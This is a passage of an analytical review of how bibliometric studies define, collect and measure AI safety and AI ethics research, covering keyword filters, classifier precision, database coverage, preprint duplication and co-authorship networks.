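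Growth in the number of papers could also blur the border between two clusters on a map. If 2% of papers always fall in the gap between them, a map of 500 papers has ten dots there and a map of 10,000 has 200, so the border looks less distinct even though the proportions haven't changed. Li and colleagues say that the darker colours on their maps partly represent a larger volume of papers.

A citation network can also look denser when drawn, even as the share of paper pairs that are linked falls. If 1,000 papers each cite ten others in the network, about 2% of pairs are linked. If the network grows to 10,000 papers that each cite ten others, it has ten times as many links, but only about 0.2% of pairs are linked.

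There are ways to control for growth. *More of the same* compared each paper with a reference sample of fixed size, and similarity still rose. Averages like the one Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used don't have this problem, because adding more papers of the same kinds leaves them unchanged. Li and colleagues themselves define a ratio that divides the citations from one subfield to another by the number expected by chance:

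expected citations from i to j = (Nᵢ/N) × (Nⱼ/N) × C,

where Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of papers in the two subfields, N is the total number of papers and C is the total number of citations. If every subfield doubles in size and citation habits stay the same, both the real and the expected citations double, so the ratio doesn't change.

But the formula doesn't match the null model they describe, which holds fixed the number of citations each subfield gives and receives. The formula uses the number of papers instead. Computer vision has 27% of the papers. If it received 40% of the citations because its papers were popular in every subfield, its ratio would be about 1.5 (0.40/0.27) even if no subfield had a special connection to it.

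Li and colleagues base their claim of unification on the maps, not on this ratio. They conclude overall that AI has moved towards "structural differentiation", because the subfields differ in their ties to industry and their patterns of collaboration.

### Why both headline results can be right

Safety and ethics papers could become more similar in wording even if the split in co-authorship that Roytburg and Miller reported persists. In the invented abstracts, the similarity between the two fields almost tripled without any joint papers.

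Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately studied shared problems and left the relations between the communities to sociologists, and they don't claim that the communities have merged. They add that a map of overlapping problems won't be enough if researchers remain isolated from one another.

The two studies also drew their safety papers from different sources, the co-authorship study from conferences and the similarity study mostly from websites. Even if the two results did conflict, the choice of papers could be the reason.

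Authors who work on both subjects might explain both results. Just over half of the authors in Roytburg and Miller's network had used both safety and ethics keywords, often in separate papers. They could carry ideas from one field to the other without bringing their co-authors together. A researcher could test this by measuring the change in similarity separately for papers by these authors and papers by people who kept to one subject. A rise mainly in the papers by authors who used both sets of keywords would suggest that they are carrying ideas across. If the rise were just as strong in the other papers, a shared influence such as language models or AI writing tools would be more likely.

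## How much does the choice of search words decide the result?

Studies have counted between 383 and about 45,000 AI safety papers, partly because they searched different sources and partly because they defined the field differently. The definition also affects which topics dominate the field and how fast it seems to grow. In some studies, it largely determines the answer to the main question.

### Why a good filter can return mostly irrelevant papers

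Recall is the share of relevant papers that a filter returns. The false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant papers that it returns. Precision is the share of returned papers that are relevant.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 conference papers are about AI safety. A filter finds 180 of them, so its recall is 90%. It also returns 490 of the other 9,800 papers, a false-positive rate of 5%. Despite the high recall and low false-positive rate, its precision is only 27%, because just 180 of the 670 papers it returns are about safety.

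Precision depends on how common the subject is:

precision = (recall × s) / (recall × s + false-positive rate × (1 − s)),

where s is the share of relevant papers in the whole collection. If half of the 10,000 papers were about safety, the same filter would have a precision of 95%. A test on a sample with many relevant papers can therefore make a filter look far more precise than it will be on a whole conference.

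### The keywords in *Mind the Gap!*

Roytburg and Miller drew up their keywords by reading surveys of the two fields, then had two graduate researchers review the keywords. They report 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, although the lists printed in the December 2025 version contain 81 and 82. Many of the keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "predictive policing" for ethics, identify their field well.

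Some keywords are too general. "Testing" and "validation" are safety keywords, but people test and validate things in every branch of machine learning. "Marginalization" is an ethics keyword, but in statistics it means summing over the possible values of a variable. The printed lists also lack obvious words such as "fairness" and "alignment", which appear only in longer phrases such as "group fairness" and "AI alignment research". An abstract about "fairness in hiring" that mentions "testing" and no other keyword would therefore count as pure safety.

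Papers on the same subject can also count as either safety or ethics, depending on the author's choice of word. "Interpretability", "explainability" and "AI transparency" are safety keywords, but "transparency" alone is an ethics keyword. If two papers are about how a bank should explain a refused loan, and one uses "explainability" and the other "transparency", the first counts as safety and the second as ethics. In a study of how separate the fields are, a difference in vocabulary can therefore look like a division between fields.

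### What do the false-positive figures refer to?

Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. The keywords found 68 of the safety papers (a recall of 90.67%) and 60 of the ethics papers (80%). Recall on other papers is probably lower, because the safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords.

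The reported false-positive rates are 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. Roytburg and Miller considered these high and added a language model as a second filter. The numbers at each stage were:

| Venue | Papers collected | Matched a keyword | Kept by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing venues | 52,604 | 6,174 (11.7%) | 2,156 (35% of matches) |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 (12.8%) | 1,038 (53%) |
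| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 (7.2%) | 779 (76%) |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 (5.8%) | 602 (98%) |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 (5.6%) | 406 (90%) |
| FAccT | 890 | 843 (94.7%) | 814 (97%) |
| AIES | 583 | 560 (96.1%) | 535 (96%) |
| SaTML | 130 | 115 (88.5%) | 112 (97%) |
| Total, as reported | 102,329 | 11,831 (11.6%) | 6,442 (54%) |

(The venue figures for keyword matches add up to 11,746, slightly less than the reported total.)

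The false-positive rates can't describe how this filter treated unrelated papers. If 56% of unrelated NeurIPS papers matched an ethics keyword, about 8,600 papers, more than half of the conference, should have passed the keyword step, but only 1,970 did.

The two rates correspond exactly to 31 and 42 papers out of 75, so they may instead refer to confusion between the fields. Perhaps 31 of the 75 ethics papers matched a safety keyword and 42 of the 75 safety papers matched an ethics keyword, which would fit the low pass rate at NeurIPS. If so, about half of the papers in the final corpus should match both lists, but only 9.5% do. The test may also have used longer texts or looser matching than the real filter. In that case the recall figures don't apply to the real filter either, and it may have missed many more papers than the test suggests.

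### A language model chose the papers, but keywords labelled them

The language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, filtered the matching papers by title and abstract, keeping those whose main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. It rejected 46% of them. The rejection rate differed surprisingly between similar conferences, from 2% at ICLR to 47% at NeurIPS, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain why. NeurIPS papers had also matched the keywords more than twice as often as ICLR papers. The final shares are much closer, at 5.7% of ICLR papers and 6.7% of NeurIPS papers, so this second filter may have removed most of the excess matches at NeurIPS.

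Two annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, while one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the annotators, but that number is the raw agreement rate, 111/120. If about half of the papers were relevant, kappa would be about 0.85, which is still high.

This check supports the precision of the final corpus but doesn't measure its recall, because all 120 papers had already matched a keyword. The keyword step removed 90,498 papers. If 1% of those were relevant, the study missed about 900 papers and found 88% of the relevant ones; if 5% were relevant, it missed about 4,500 and found only 59%. Reading a random sample of 300 rejected papers would narrow this range. If none of them were relevant, the share of relevant papers among all those rejected would probably be below 1%, because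 the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval would be about 3/300.

Roytburg and Miller also had the model label each paper as safety or ethics, but they still calculated the papers' scores from keywords. Even if the model had correctly labelled the abstract on fairness in hiring as ethics, the score would still have made it pure safety. These scores determine each author's label and therefore the 83.1% homophily. Recalculating homophily with the model's labels would show how much it depends on the keywords, but there would be no mixed papers because the model had to choose one field for each.

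### Other boundaries produce other fields

An early alternative used citations to find relevant papers that keywords alone would miss. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used clusters built by their employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had grouped the world's scientific papers by their citations. They looked for AI clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of their keywords, and found 42. After reading titles and samples of abstracts, they kept eight clusters with 15,197 papers in total, under 1% of AI research at the time. The largest was almost entirely about adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a system fail.

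Toner and Acharya treated some words in the opposite way to Roytburg and Miller. They used "transparency" to find safety research and rejected "distributional shift", a safety keyword in *Mind the Gap!*, as too broad. Their main count also left out two of the field's best-known works, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Both were in a ninth cluster, which Toner and Acharya described separately because it was not mainly technical.

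The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, trained a classifier on a much broader definition. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, the field covers research on making AI systems work as intended in the real world with few harmful side effects. That includes explainability, unwanted bias and methods for implementing a particular idea of fairness. It normally excludes arguments about what fairness is, and most research on privacy. ETO would therefore classify a method for removing gender bias from a model as AI safety, while Roytburg and Miller would classify it as AI ethics. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of AI research.

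ETO's *Documentation* reports that the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% on articles that staff had labelled by hand. Its other scores imply that about 31% of those articles were about safety, and that the classifier wrongly accepted about 13% of the rest. If it had made mistakes at that rate across all AI research, it would have flagged at least 13% of the total, but it flagged 2%. Ordinary AI papers must be easier to reject than the ones in the test, so we don't know what share of the 45,000 flagged articles are about safety.

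Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched Web of Science and a similar index, Scopus, for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which closed in November 2023, returned 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading all of these, they kept 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and many others were about reinforcement learning under safety constraints.

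The review concludes that AI safety is much wider than work on existential risk. It shows that a great deal of practical research has safety as a stated aim. It is weaker evidence about how much of the field such work makes up, because "robust", one of the search words, is also a standard term in statistics and control engineering. A search for "corrigibility" and "scalable oversight" would have returned a very different set of papers.

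Two studies from 2026 used language models to classify every paper at major conferences, with narrower definitions. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten venues between 2020 and 2025. It defines safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and puts reliability and explainability for narrower or deployed models in a separate class. The forum post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses similar classes for 55,794 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026. Its largest safety topic is interpretability, with 657 papers, while only nine papers are on AI control, the study of how to limit the damage a misaligned system could do.

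| Study | Method | Safety papers | Is bias research safety? | Is explainability research safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Keywords, citation clusters, reading | 15,197 | Not searched for | Yes |
| ETO | Classifier trained on hand labels | About 45,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Keywords, citations, reading | 383 | If the search found it | If the search found it |
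| Roytburg and Miller | Keywords, language model | 2,874 pure, 609 mixed | No, ethics | Yes |
| Silva and Oduro | Language model | 2,182 | No, ethics | Mostly a separate class |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Language model | 2,328 | No, ethics | Mostly a separate class |

Much of the variation in size comes from the sources, since ETO searched a database of over 280 million articles and the conference studies covered only a few venues. But Silva and Oduro found fewer safety papers than Roytburg and Miller despite using many of the same conferences and having the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which Roytburg and Miller lacked. Silva and Oduro put reliability and explainability in a separate class, which probably explains part of the gap. Roytburg and Miller also included workshops and extra language venues, which may explain some of the rest.

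Estimates of growth differ too. By ETO's definition, the yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted nine papers in 2019 and 101 in 2023, an elevenfold increase in a shorter time. The elevenfold figure is unstable because it starts from so few papers, and the two counts draw on different sources, but the definitions probably matter as well. Research on robustness and bias was already common in 2018, when research on the risks of highly capable models was still rare.

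Researchers can avoid keywords by selecting papers by venue, but this also misses many papers. The *Mind the Gap!* corpus contains 2,959 pure ethics papers but only 1,349 papers of any kind from FAccT and AIES, so a study that took its ethics papers only from those two conferences would miss at least 54% of the pure ethics papers.

Selecting papers by institution can also miss relevant work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that only about 600 of some 2,300 safety papers had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on its list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. Even for a chosen institution, the collection may be incomplete. One commenter on *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* pointed out that the collection missed about half of Google DeepMind's papers on mechanistic interpretability.

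### When the definition contains the answer

Harding and Kirk-Giannini identify three competing ideas of AI safety behind the lack of consensus on the field's boundaries. On the simplest, which they call the Safety Conception, AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On the Catastrophic Conception, it is mainly about disasters that future systems might cause. On the Engineering Conception, it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. The Engineering Conception leaves out Bostrom's theoretical arguments about superintelligence, which are central to the Catastrophic Conception.

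Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the Safety Conception on the grounds that it best explains what the field's very different projects have in common and would encourage people to judge efforts to reduce harm on their merits. This is an argument about how people should use the term "AI safety", so a study of existing communities could reasonably choose a narrower definition.

The choice of search words changes the question being studied. On the Safety Conception, a gap between people who study bias and people who study loss of control would be a gap within AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also allow a project to belong to several fields, but a classifier that assigns each paper to exactly one class can't find that overlap.

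Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety neglects racism against Black people, and report that none of their 2,182 safety papers makes race central. This result nearly follows from their definitions. They had the model classify each paper by its main focus and listed discrimination under AI ethics, so papers mainly about racial discrimination would almost always be classified as ethics. Under ETO's definition, some of those papers would have counted as safety.

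The paper's other findings depend less on the definitions. Only eight safety papers mention race, although the definitions allow safety papers to mention it. Of 254 papers focused on race, 55% appeared at three ethics venues that published 2.5% of the corpus. That comparison doesn't use the safety label, so it is stronger evidence that the large technical conferences publish little work on race.

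### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to repeat the analysis with several keyword lists and report all the results. Roytburg and Miller could drop "testing" and "validation", add "fairness", and assign "interpretability" and "transparency" to the same field. If homophily stayed near 83% each time, the choice of words would matter less than it seems. A large change would show that the result depends on a few disputed terms.

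Lists of search words that look equally sensible can return quite different papers. *Comparing Retrieval Strategies to Capture Interdisciplinary Scientific Research* (2025) tested four ways of finding research that combines neuroscience and computer science. The two keyword strategies overlapped by 54%, and the two citation strategies by only 33%. Lists that return similar papers can still be incomplete, because they may all omit the same term, especially a new one.

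Following citations can find papers that use words a searcher might not think of. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 forum post, started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used the language model Claude to pick out about 3,000 on AI safety. The author warns that the result is biased towards the starting papers.

That bias is especially harmful in a study of how separate two fields are. If researchers collect safety papers by following citations from other safety papers, the collection will be closely connected because of how they built it. They might never find a safety paper that cites mostly ethics research. Roytburg and Miller gave a similar reason for not collecting preprints this way.

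A classifier trained on expert labels can do better than keywords. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compared several ways of finding AI papers in general, and a model trained on arXiv's subject labels performed much better than the alternatives. But the leading repositories have no category for AI safety, so ETO had to write its own definition and label papers by hand.

Language models make it much easier to apply a written definition to every paper, including those that contain none of the expected words. Publishing the prompt lets other people see how the field was defined and rerun the classification with a different definition. The post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* includes its prompt, scoring rules and the model's reasoning for each paper, but doesn't report how often the model's classifications matched those of human readers.

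Human checks need to cover rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and to test whether papers belong to safety or ethics as well as whether they are relevant. These checks are limited because readers disagree. When ETO had 256 articles labelled twice, the two readers agreed on only 75% of them, despite using the same definition. Researchers could publish a list of the disputed papers and repeat the analysis with those papers moved to the other field to see whether a reported divide depends on them.

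## Which writings are missing from the data, and does it matter?

A keyword list or a classifier can find only the papers in the database it searches. Coverage is the share of a field's writings, and of their references, that a database holds. It is a particular problem for AI safety because researchers in the field publish at conferences that some databases record badly, and also write preprints and forum posts.

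Whether gaps in the data change a result depends on what is missing. Suppose a co-authorship network has 100 links, 80 within groups and 20 between them, so homophily (the share of links within groups) is 80%. A database that misses a random 30% of the links leaves, on average, 56 within groups and 14 between them, which is still 80%. But if the 30 missing links all come from preprints, the result could change. If 20 of them are within groups and 10 between, homophily rises to 86% (60 of 70). If all 30 are within groups, it falls to 71% (50 of 70).

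Even random gaps distort measures based on paths, because a path is lost when any of its links is missing. If each link has a 70% chance of being in the database, a given four-link path has only a 24% chance of being complete (0.7⁴), though other paths between the same papers may remain.

### What the databases hold

Web of Science and Scopus include only selected journals and proceedings. Dimensions, a newer commercial database, is meant to include all scholarly work. OpenAlex, which is free, replaced Microsoft's discontinued academic database in 2022. Semantic Scholar also covers all fields, while DBLP covers only computer science.

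Visser, van Eck and Waltman (2020), in *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources*, compared several of these databases on documents from 2008 to 2017. The part of Web of Science that the team could use held 23 million documents, Scopus 27 million, Dimensions 36 million and Microsoft's database 73 million. The smaller databases still held documents that larger ones lacked. Scopus had many conference papers that were missing from Dimensions, and Web of Science had many that were missing from Scopus. The counts use data from 2018 and 2019, so they are out of date.

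Conference papers are still a problem. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) found that many computer science venues in OpenAlex had missing or confused names. The researchers therefore started from DBLP and took reference lists from OpenAlex. They accepted a match if the year was the same, the authors' surnames were in the same order, and the titles differed by no more than 25%. This gave them 3.7 million papers.

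*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), a study of where language processing researchers publish, needed five sources to assemble 141,710 papers. DBLP supplied 62,172 and the ACL Anthology 49,342. The rest came from Semantic Scholar and two sites that host machine learning papers, PMLR and OpenReview. Few of the papers from general machine learning conferences had DOIs.

The lack of DOIs limits how far the most reassuring study of OpenAlex applies to AI safety. Culbert, Hobert and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus*, examined 16.8 million papers from 2015 to 2022 that all three databases held. OpenAlex had 586 million references for these papers, and the other two had about 725 million each. Most of that gap arises because OpenAlex keeps a reference only if it has a record for the cited work, while the other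 two also keep references to works they have no record for. If we count only references to works with their own records, OpenAlex had 34.9 per paper and the others had 33.4. But Culbert and colleagues matched papers by DOI, so their sample probably contains few papers from NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

The references that OpenAlex drops also matter more in some fields than in others. If an alignment paper cites 20 papers, 10 forum posts and 10 company reports, and OpenAlex has no records for the posts and reports, the paper will appear to have 20 references instead of 40. A citation network built from that record can't show any influence that came through the forum.

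Outside the sample that Culbert and colleagues studied, OpenAlex's records are much less complete. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, found that 64% of the database's 271 million records had no references and 40% had no abstract. The first figure overstates the problem, because the records include millions of library guides, covers and similar items that one wouldn't expect to have references. But some research articles are also missing references. One that Borrego and Urbano checked had nine references, but OpenAlex listed only five. Missing abstracts are a problem for topic models and embeddings, and they are not spread evenly. Some large publishers, including Elsevier and IEEE, deposited no abstracts in 2023 and 2024 in Crossref, one of OpenAlex's main sources.

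The newest work is the hardest to find. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which built a collection of recent AI papers, reports that every index it tried was slow to add recent preprints. Its collection could also miss a preprint that nobody had cited yet. A large share of AI safety papers are recent because the field is growing fast, so this delay affects it more than it would an older field.

Databases also differ in the languages and regions they cover. Visser and colleagues found that 96% of the documents in the part of Web of Science they studied were in English, compared with 90% in Scopus and 86% in Dimensions. Only 21% of the non-English documents in Scopus were also in Web of Science. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) counted 890,981 African publications in OpenAlex and 300,492 in Scopus, nearly all of which were also in OpenAlex.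 But according to *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025), OpenAlex's African records contain less information about institutions and references than those in the commercial indexes. *Beyond openness* (2025) found that OpenAlex's records of Chinese journal articles often lack DOIs, volume numbers and page numbers. The conferences in Roytburg and Miller's corpus publish in English, so their network can't show whether safety and ethics researchers who publish in Chinese work together.

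### One paper with two records

Suppose that a paper on auditing chatbots comes out as a preprint and appears at FAccT a year later. Sixty safety papers and 40 ethics papers cite it. Most of the safety authors cite the preprint, because they read it when it was new, while most of the ethics authors cite the conference version. If the database keeps the two versions apart, it splits the citations like this:

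| Record | Citing safety papers | Citing ethics papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Conference paper | 10 | 35 | 22% |
| Both merged | 60 | 40 | 60% |

A study that includes only conference papers would count 45 of the 100 citations, which would make the paper appear to have mattered mainly to ethics researchers. The split also affects bibliographic coupling. A safety paper that cites the preprint and an ethics paper that cites the conference version would appear to have no reference in common.

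Real splits can be large. Borrego and Urbano found a *Nature* article with two records in OpenAlex, one with 3,729 citations and the other with 66,550. Li and colleagues report that "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture behind today's language models, had 206,819 citations in Google Scholar but only 6,466 in OpenAlex. They attribute the gap to separate records for the paper's versions, although Google Scholar also counts citations from many more sources. They argue that the problem hardly affects their comparisons because they counted citations in the same way for every subfield. That is true only if the subfields have similar habits in which versions they cite. In the invented example, the database counts citations in the same way for both fields, but the result is still wrong because safety and ethics authors cite different versions.

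Merging preprints with their published versions is difficult because arXiv often has no record of where a paper was later published. In *PreprintResolver*, Bloch, Rückert and Friedrich (2023) found that 78% of arXiv's computer science preprints had neither a DOI nor a journal reference. They searched four databases for published versions of a random sample of 1,000 such preprints, all posted before 2022. They found published versions of 603 in at least one database, with 511 in DBLP, 487 in Semantic Scholar, 468 through Crossref and 299 in OpenAlex. Someone who combined preprints with published papers and matched them using only OpenAlex would have counted at least half of those 603 papers twice.

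The other 397 preprints may never have been published, or the program may have failed to recognise the published version. The program required nearly identical titles unless a database linked the two versions directly, and authors often change a title after review. Bloch and colleagues checked 100 of the matches by hand and found at least one plausible result for each. But they recommend the tool for single papers that someone will check, not for large batches.

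The six databases compare as follows:

| Database | Conference papers | References | Preprints and published versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Selective | Very few missing lists | An older study matched under 20% of computer science preprints to it |
| Scopus | Selective, but larger | Few missing lists | Does not credit a citation of a preprint to the published paper |
| Dimensions | Broad, but lacks many that Scopus has | Only those it can match to a record | Not tested in these studies |
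| OpenAlex | Broad, but with many confused venue names | Only those to works it holds | Often has separate records |
| Semantic Scholar | Broad | Has citation counts for most language processing papers | Often links the preprint to the published version |
| DBLP | Extensive, but only computer science | None of its own | Had published versions of 51% of the sampled preprints |

A person can also have several records. Claudia Goldin, a Nobel laureate in economics, has three author profiles in OpenAlex. The opposite error, merging several people into one profile, happens most often with common Chinese names. Li and colleagues mention a profile under the name Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications. Either error can distort a co-authorship network. In the earlier example of two trios joined by a paper by C and D, splitting C into two profiles could disconnect the trios. Merging a safety researcher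 with an ethics researcher of the same name would create a false broker between the two fields.

Li and colleagues point out that such extreme profiles are rare, and that only 0.31% of their 111,329 authors had an h-index above 100 (more than 100 papers with more than 100 citations each). Profiles this rare should have little effect on averages, but they could distort claims about brokers, which often concern the best-connected 1% of authors. A few hundred false profiles could make up a good part of that group.

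### Should a study include preprints?

Roytburg and Miller object to preprints mainly because papers without peer review may not represent participation in a research community. Requiring peer review is sensible when deciding which findings to trust. It is less relevant to studying who works with whom, because people who write a bad paper together have still worked together. Review may also remove some kinds of paper more than others. If reviewers at specialist conferences tend to reject papers that combine safety and ethics, a corpus of accepted papers will make the fields look more separate than they are.

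A co-authorship network that includes both a preprint and its published version counts one collaboration twice. In a network that links papers by shared authors, the two versions are also linked to each other, and that link would count as one within a field. Researchers can remove most duplicates by checking several databases, as Bloch and colleagues did, and then reading a sample of the pairs. A corpus without preprints avoids these duplicates but loses every paper that exists only as a preprint.

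Neither arXiv nor the conferences have a category for AI safety, so Roytburg and Miller had to filter the conference papers. They could have applied the same filters to arXiv, though this would have been a bigger job, since computer science was the main field of 393,434 preprints there by January 2023. The more serious difficulty is precision. If relevant papers are rarer on arXiv than at the chosen conferences, a larger share of the papers that pass the filters will be irrelevant.

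A dataset that includes preprints still misses some writing, because arXiv restricts what it accepts. *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice posted on arXiv's blog in October, announced that review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before submission to arXiv. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. Both kinds of paper are important for a map of AI safety and AI ethics, because position papers argue about what a field should do and reviews often cite work from several fields. Researchers who compare arXiv papers from before and after the change could mistake the effect of the new rule for a change in what people write.

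### What a collection of forum posts contained in 2022

The usual databases are less likely to include forum posts than preprints. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest attempt to include them. Its findings are now dated, since the field has grown and changed a great deal, but they show how much alignment research a corpus of papers could miss at that time.

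Kirchner and colleagues collected papers, posts, blogs, books, interview transcripts and newsletter summaries. They based their main analysis on the two largest non-overlapping sources, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv. Without the forum, the analysis would have lost three-quarters of its documents. Even this unusually broad study left a closely related forum out of its main analysis, using more than 28,000 posts from LessWrong only for comparison.

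They computed an embedding for each document from its title and abstract. Forum posts often have no abstract, so they used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They then used k-means to sort the documents into five clusters and named the clusters after looking at the articles and the most prolific authors:

| Cluster | Subject | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 |
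| Value alignment | Learning what people want and preventing systems from acting against it | 670 |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | 383 |

(The clusters add up to 3,201 documents, more than the 2,845 in the two sources.)

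The three more theoretical clusters (foundations, values and governance) appeared mostly on the forum, and the two applied ones mostly on arXiv. A study of arXiv papers alone would have concluded that alignment research was mainly about reinforcement learning and language models. The foundations cluster was the largest, and a few people wrote much of it. Stuart Armstrong had 154 documents in it, Scott Garrabrant 95 and Abram Demski 94.

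Part of the contrast between the two sources may come from style, since the opening paragraphs of a forum post differ from an abstract even when the subject is the same. The forum version of the study, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, lists this difference in format among the remaining biases. One reader worried that the researchers had clustered the documents on a flat map, where one direction seemed to reflect academic or forum style. The researchers replied that they had used all 768 dimensions of the embeddings. This avoids the distortions of a flat map but doesn't remove any difference in style from the embeddings.

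The first version of the data also showed a sharp but false drop in the number of arXiv papers after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the way they had collected papers caused the drop. They had started from a bibliography compiled in early 2020, then added later papers by hand, cautiously, to keep out irrelevant ones. The lists they used were mostly from 2020 or earlier, so newer papers were missing.

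To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that the alignment papers cited. Given one paper of each kind, the classifier scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. They applied it to arXiv's AI category and added the 4,621 papers that scored above a cutoff. With these papers included, the number of arXiv papers no longer fell and instead rose as fast as the number of forum posts.

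The explanation for the fall is convincing, but the size of the new rise is uncertain. The additions outnumber the original papers by more than six to one, and a classifier of this quality makes many mistakes. It had also learned to separate alignment papers from the works they cite, which are not typical AI papers. If it wrongly accepted a fixed share of papers, the curve would have risen as arXiv's AI category grew, even without any growth in alignment research.

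The added papers also made alignment foundations look less isolated. The original map showed gaps between foundations and the applied clusters, and the researchers described foundations as insular. The new papers filled some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment, so some of the apparent isolation may have come from the incomplete collection. However, the width of gaps on such a map is weak evidence of how separate subfields are.

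Adding forum posts would probably affect a study of wording more than a study of co-authorship. Most Alignment Forum posts had one author or a small team, and posts by one person add no co-authorship links. The forum did not let all users list several authors until 2019, so some earlier posts may have had unlisted co-authors. Posts of abstract theory about future agents probably differ in wording from FAccT papers, so a corpus that included them would probably show less similarity between safety and ethics than one made up of conference papers.

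### Two collections from 2026

The 2026 forum post that counted 2,328 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS covers a clearly defined set of papers, all those the conferences accepted. Safety's share of these papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which is still to come. The share measures growth better than the number of safety papers does, because the conferences grew from 2,701 accepted papers in 2019 to 12,249 in 2025. If safety's share had stayed at its 2019 level, the conferences would have accepted about 41 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744.

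Most of this growth came from outside the organisations and funders that specialise in safety. Safety papers with a confirmed link to one of them increased from five in 2019 to 150 in 2026, accounting for about 15% of the growth (145 of 945 papers). The true share is probably higher, because the researchers searched only for names on their own list, and only on the first page and in the first part of the acknowledgements.

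The finding also applies only to the main programmes of these three conferences. The researchers say that a large part of safety work consists of workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. If the specialist organisations publish more of their work in those forms than university researchers do, their share of the whole field is higher than their share of conference papers. The count includes only 27 papers on agent foundations, about 1% of the total. In the 2022 collection, the closest cluster, alignment foundations, made up about 31%. The dates and definitions differ, and interest in the subject may have declined, but leaving out the forum probably explains part of such a large drop.

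The PhD students built their co-authorship network from the other 2026 collection, 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that they chose by hand. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students wanted the papers that people in the field regard as its canon, so they began with landmark papers, followed posts on X and the forums, searched for work by prominent researchers, and checked the result against four expert reading lists.

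More than 95% of the authors were connected to one another, directly or through others. Universities were the most central institutions, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were less central than one would expect from their many papers. The network of institutions had an assortativity of only 0.087, close to random mixing. The students take this as a sign that collaboration between different kinds of institution may keep the field connected.

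Readers objected that 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, had contributed to about 185 papers by itself. The same reader listed several similar programmes and guessed that their websites would yield 400 to 500 papers, many of them missing from the collection. Another reader noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone had been cited by about 5,000 papers in Google Scholar, and that the students' idea of the canon came from a particular set of people.

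The choice of papers could explain some of the results. Famous papers by prominent researchers are likely to share authors, so it isn't surprising that nearly everyone is connected. Universities may also look central because fellows list their graduate programme as their affiliation, and because fellowship programmes draw mentors from universities. In a collection of 200 papers, a few with very large teams can also have a large effect on who looks central. The students divided the weight of each link by √(n − 1) for a paper with n authors, but a paper with 60 authors still adds about 230 units of weight to the network, compared with 2.1 for a paper with three.

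The students agreed that a larger corpus would be an important check and said they planned to try one. They had avoided keywords because they feared a search would distort such a fragmented field, and citations partly because it is often unclear what a citation means. These concerns are reasonable, but a list based on expert opinion has a similar problem. It can show how people who wrote well-known papers are connected, but it is poor evidence about people whose work the experts haven't noticed.

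### Work that nobody publishes

Some research is missing from every collection. Kirchner and colleagues mention talks, semi-public manuscripts, and instant messages. They also note that some important topics may have no public documents because researchers worry the information could be dangerous. Companies review what their staff may publish, and some projects end without a write-up.

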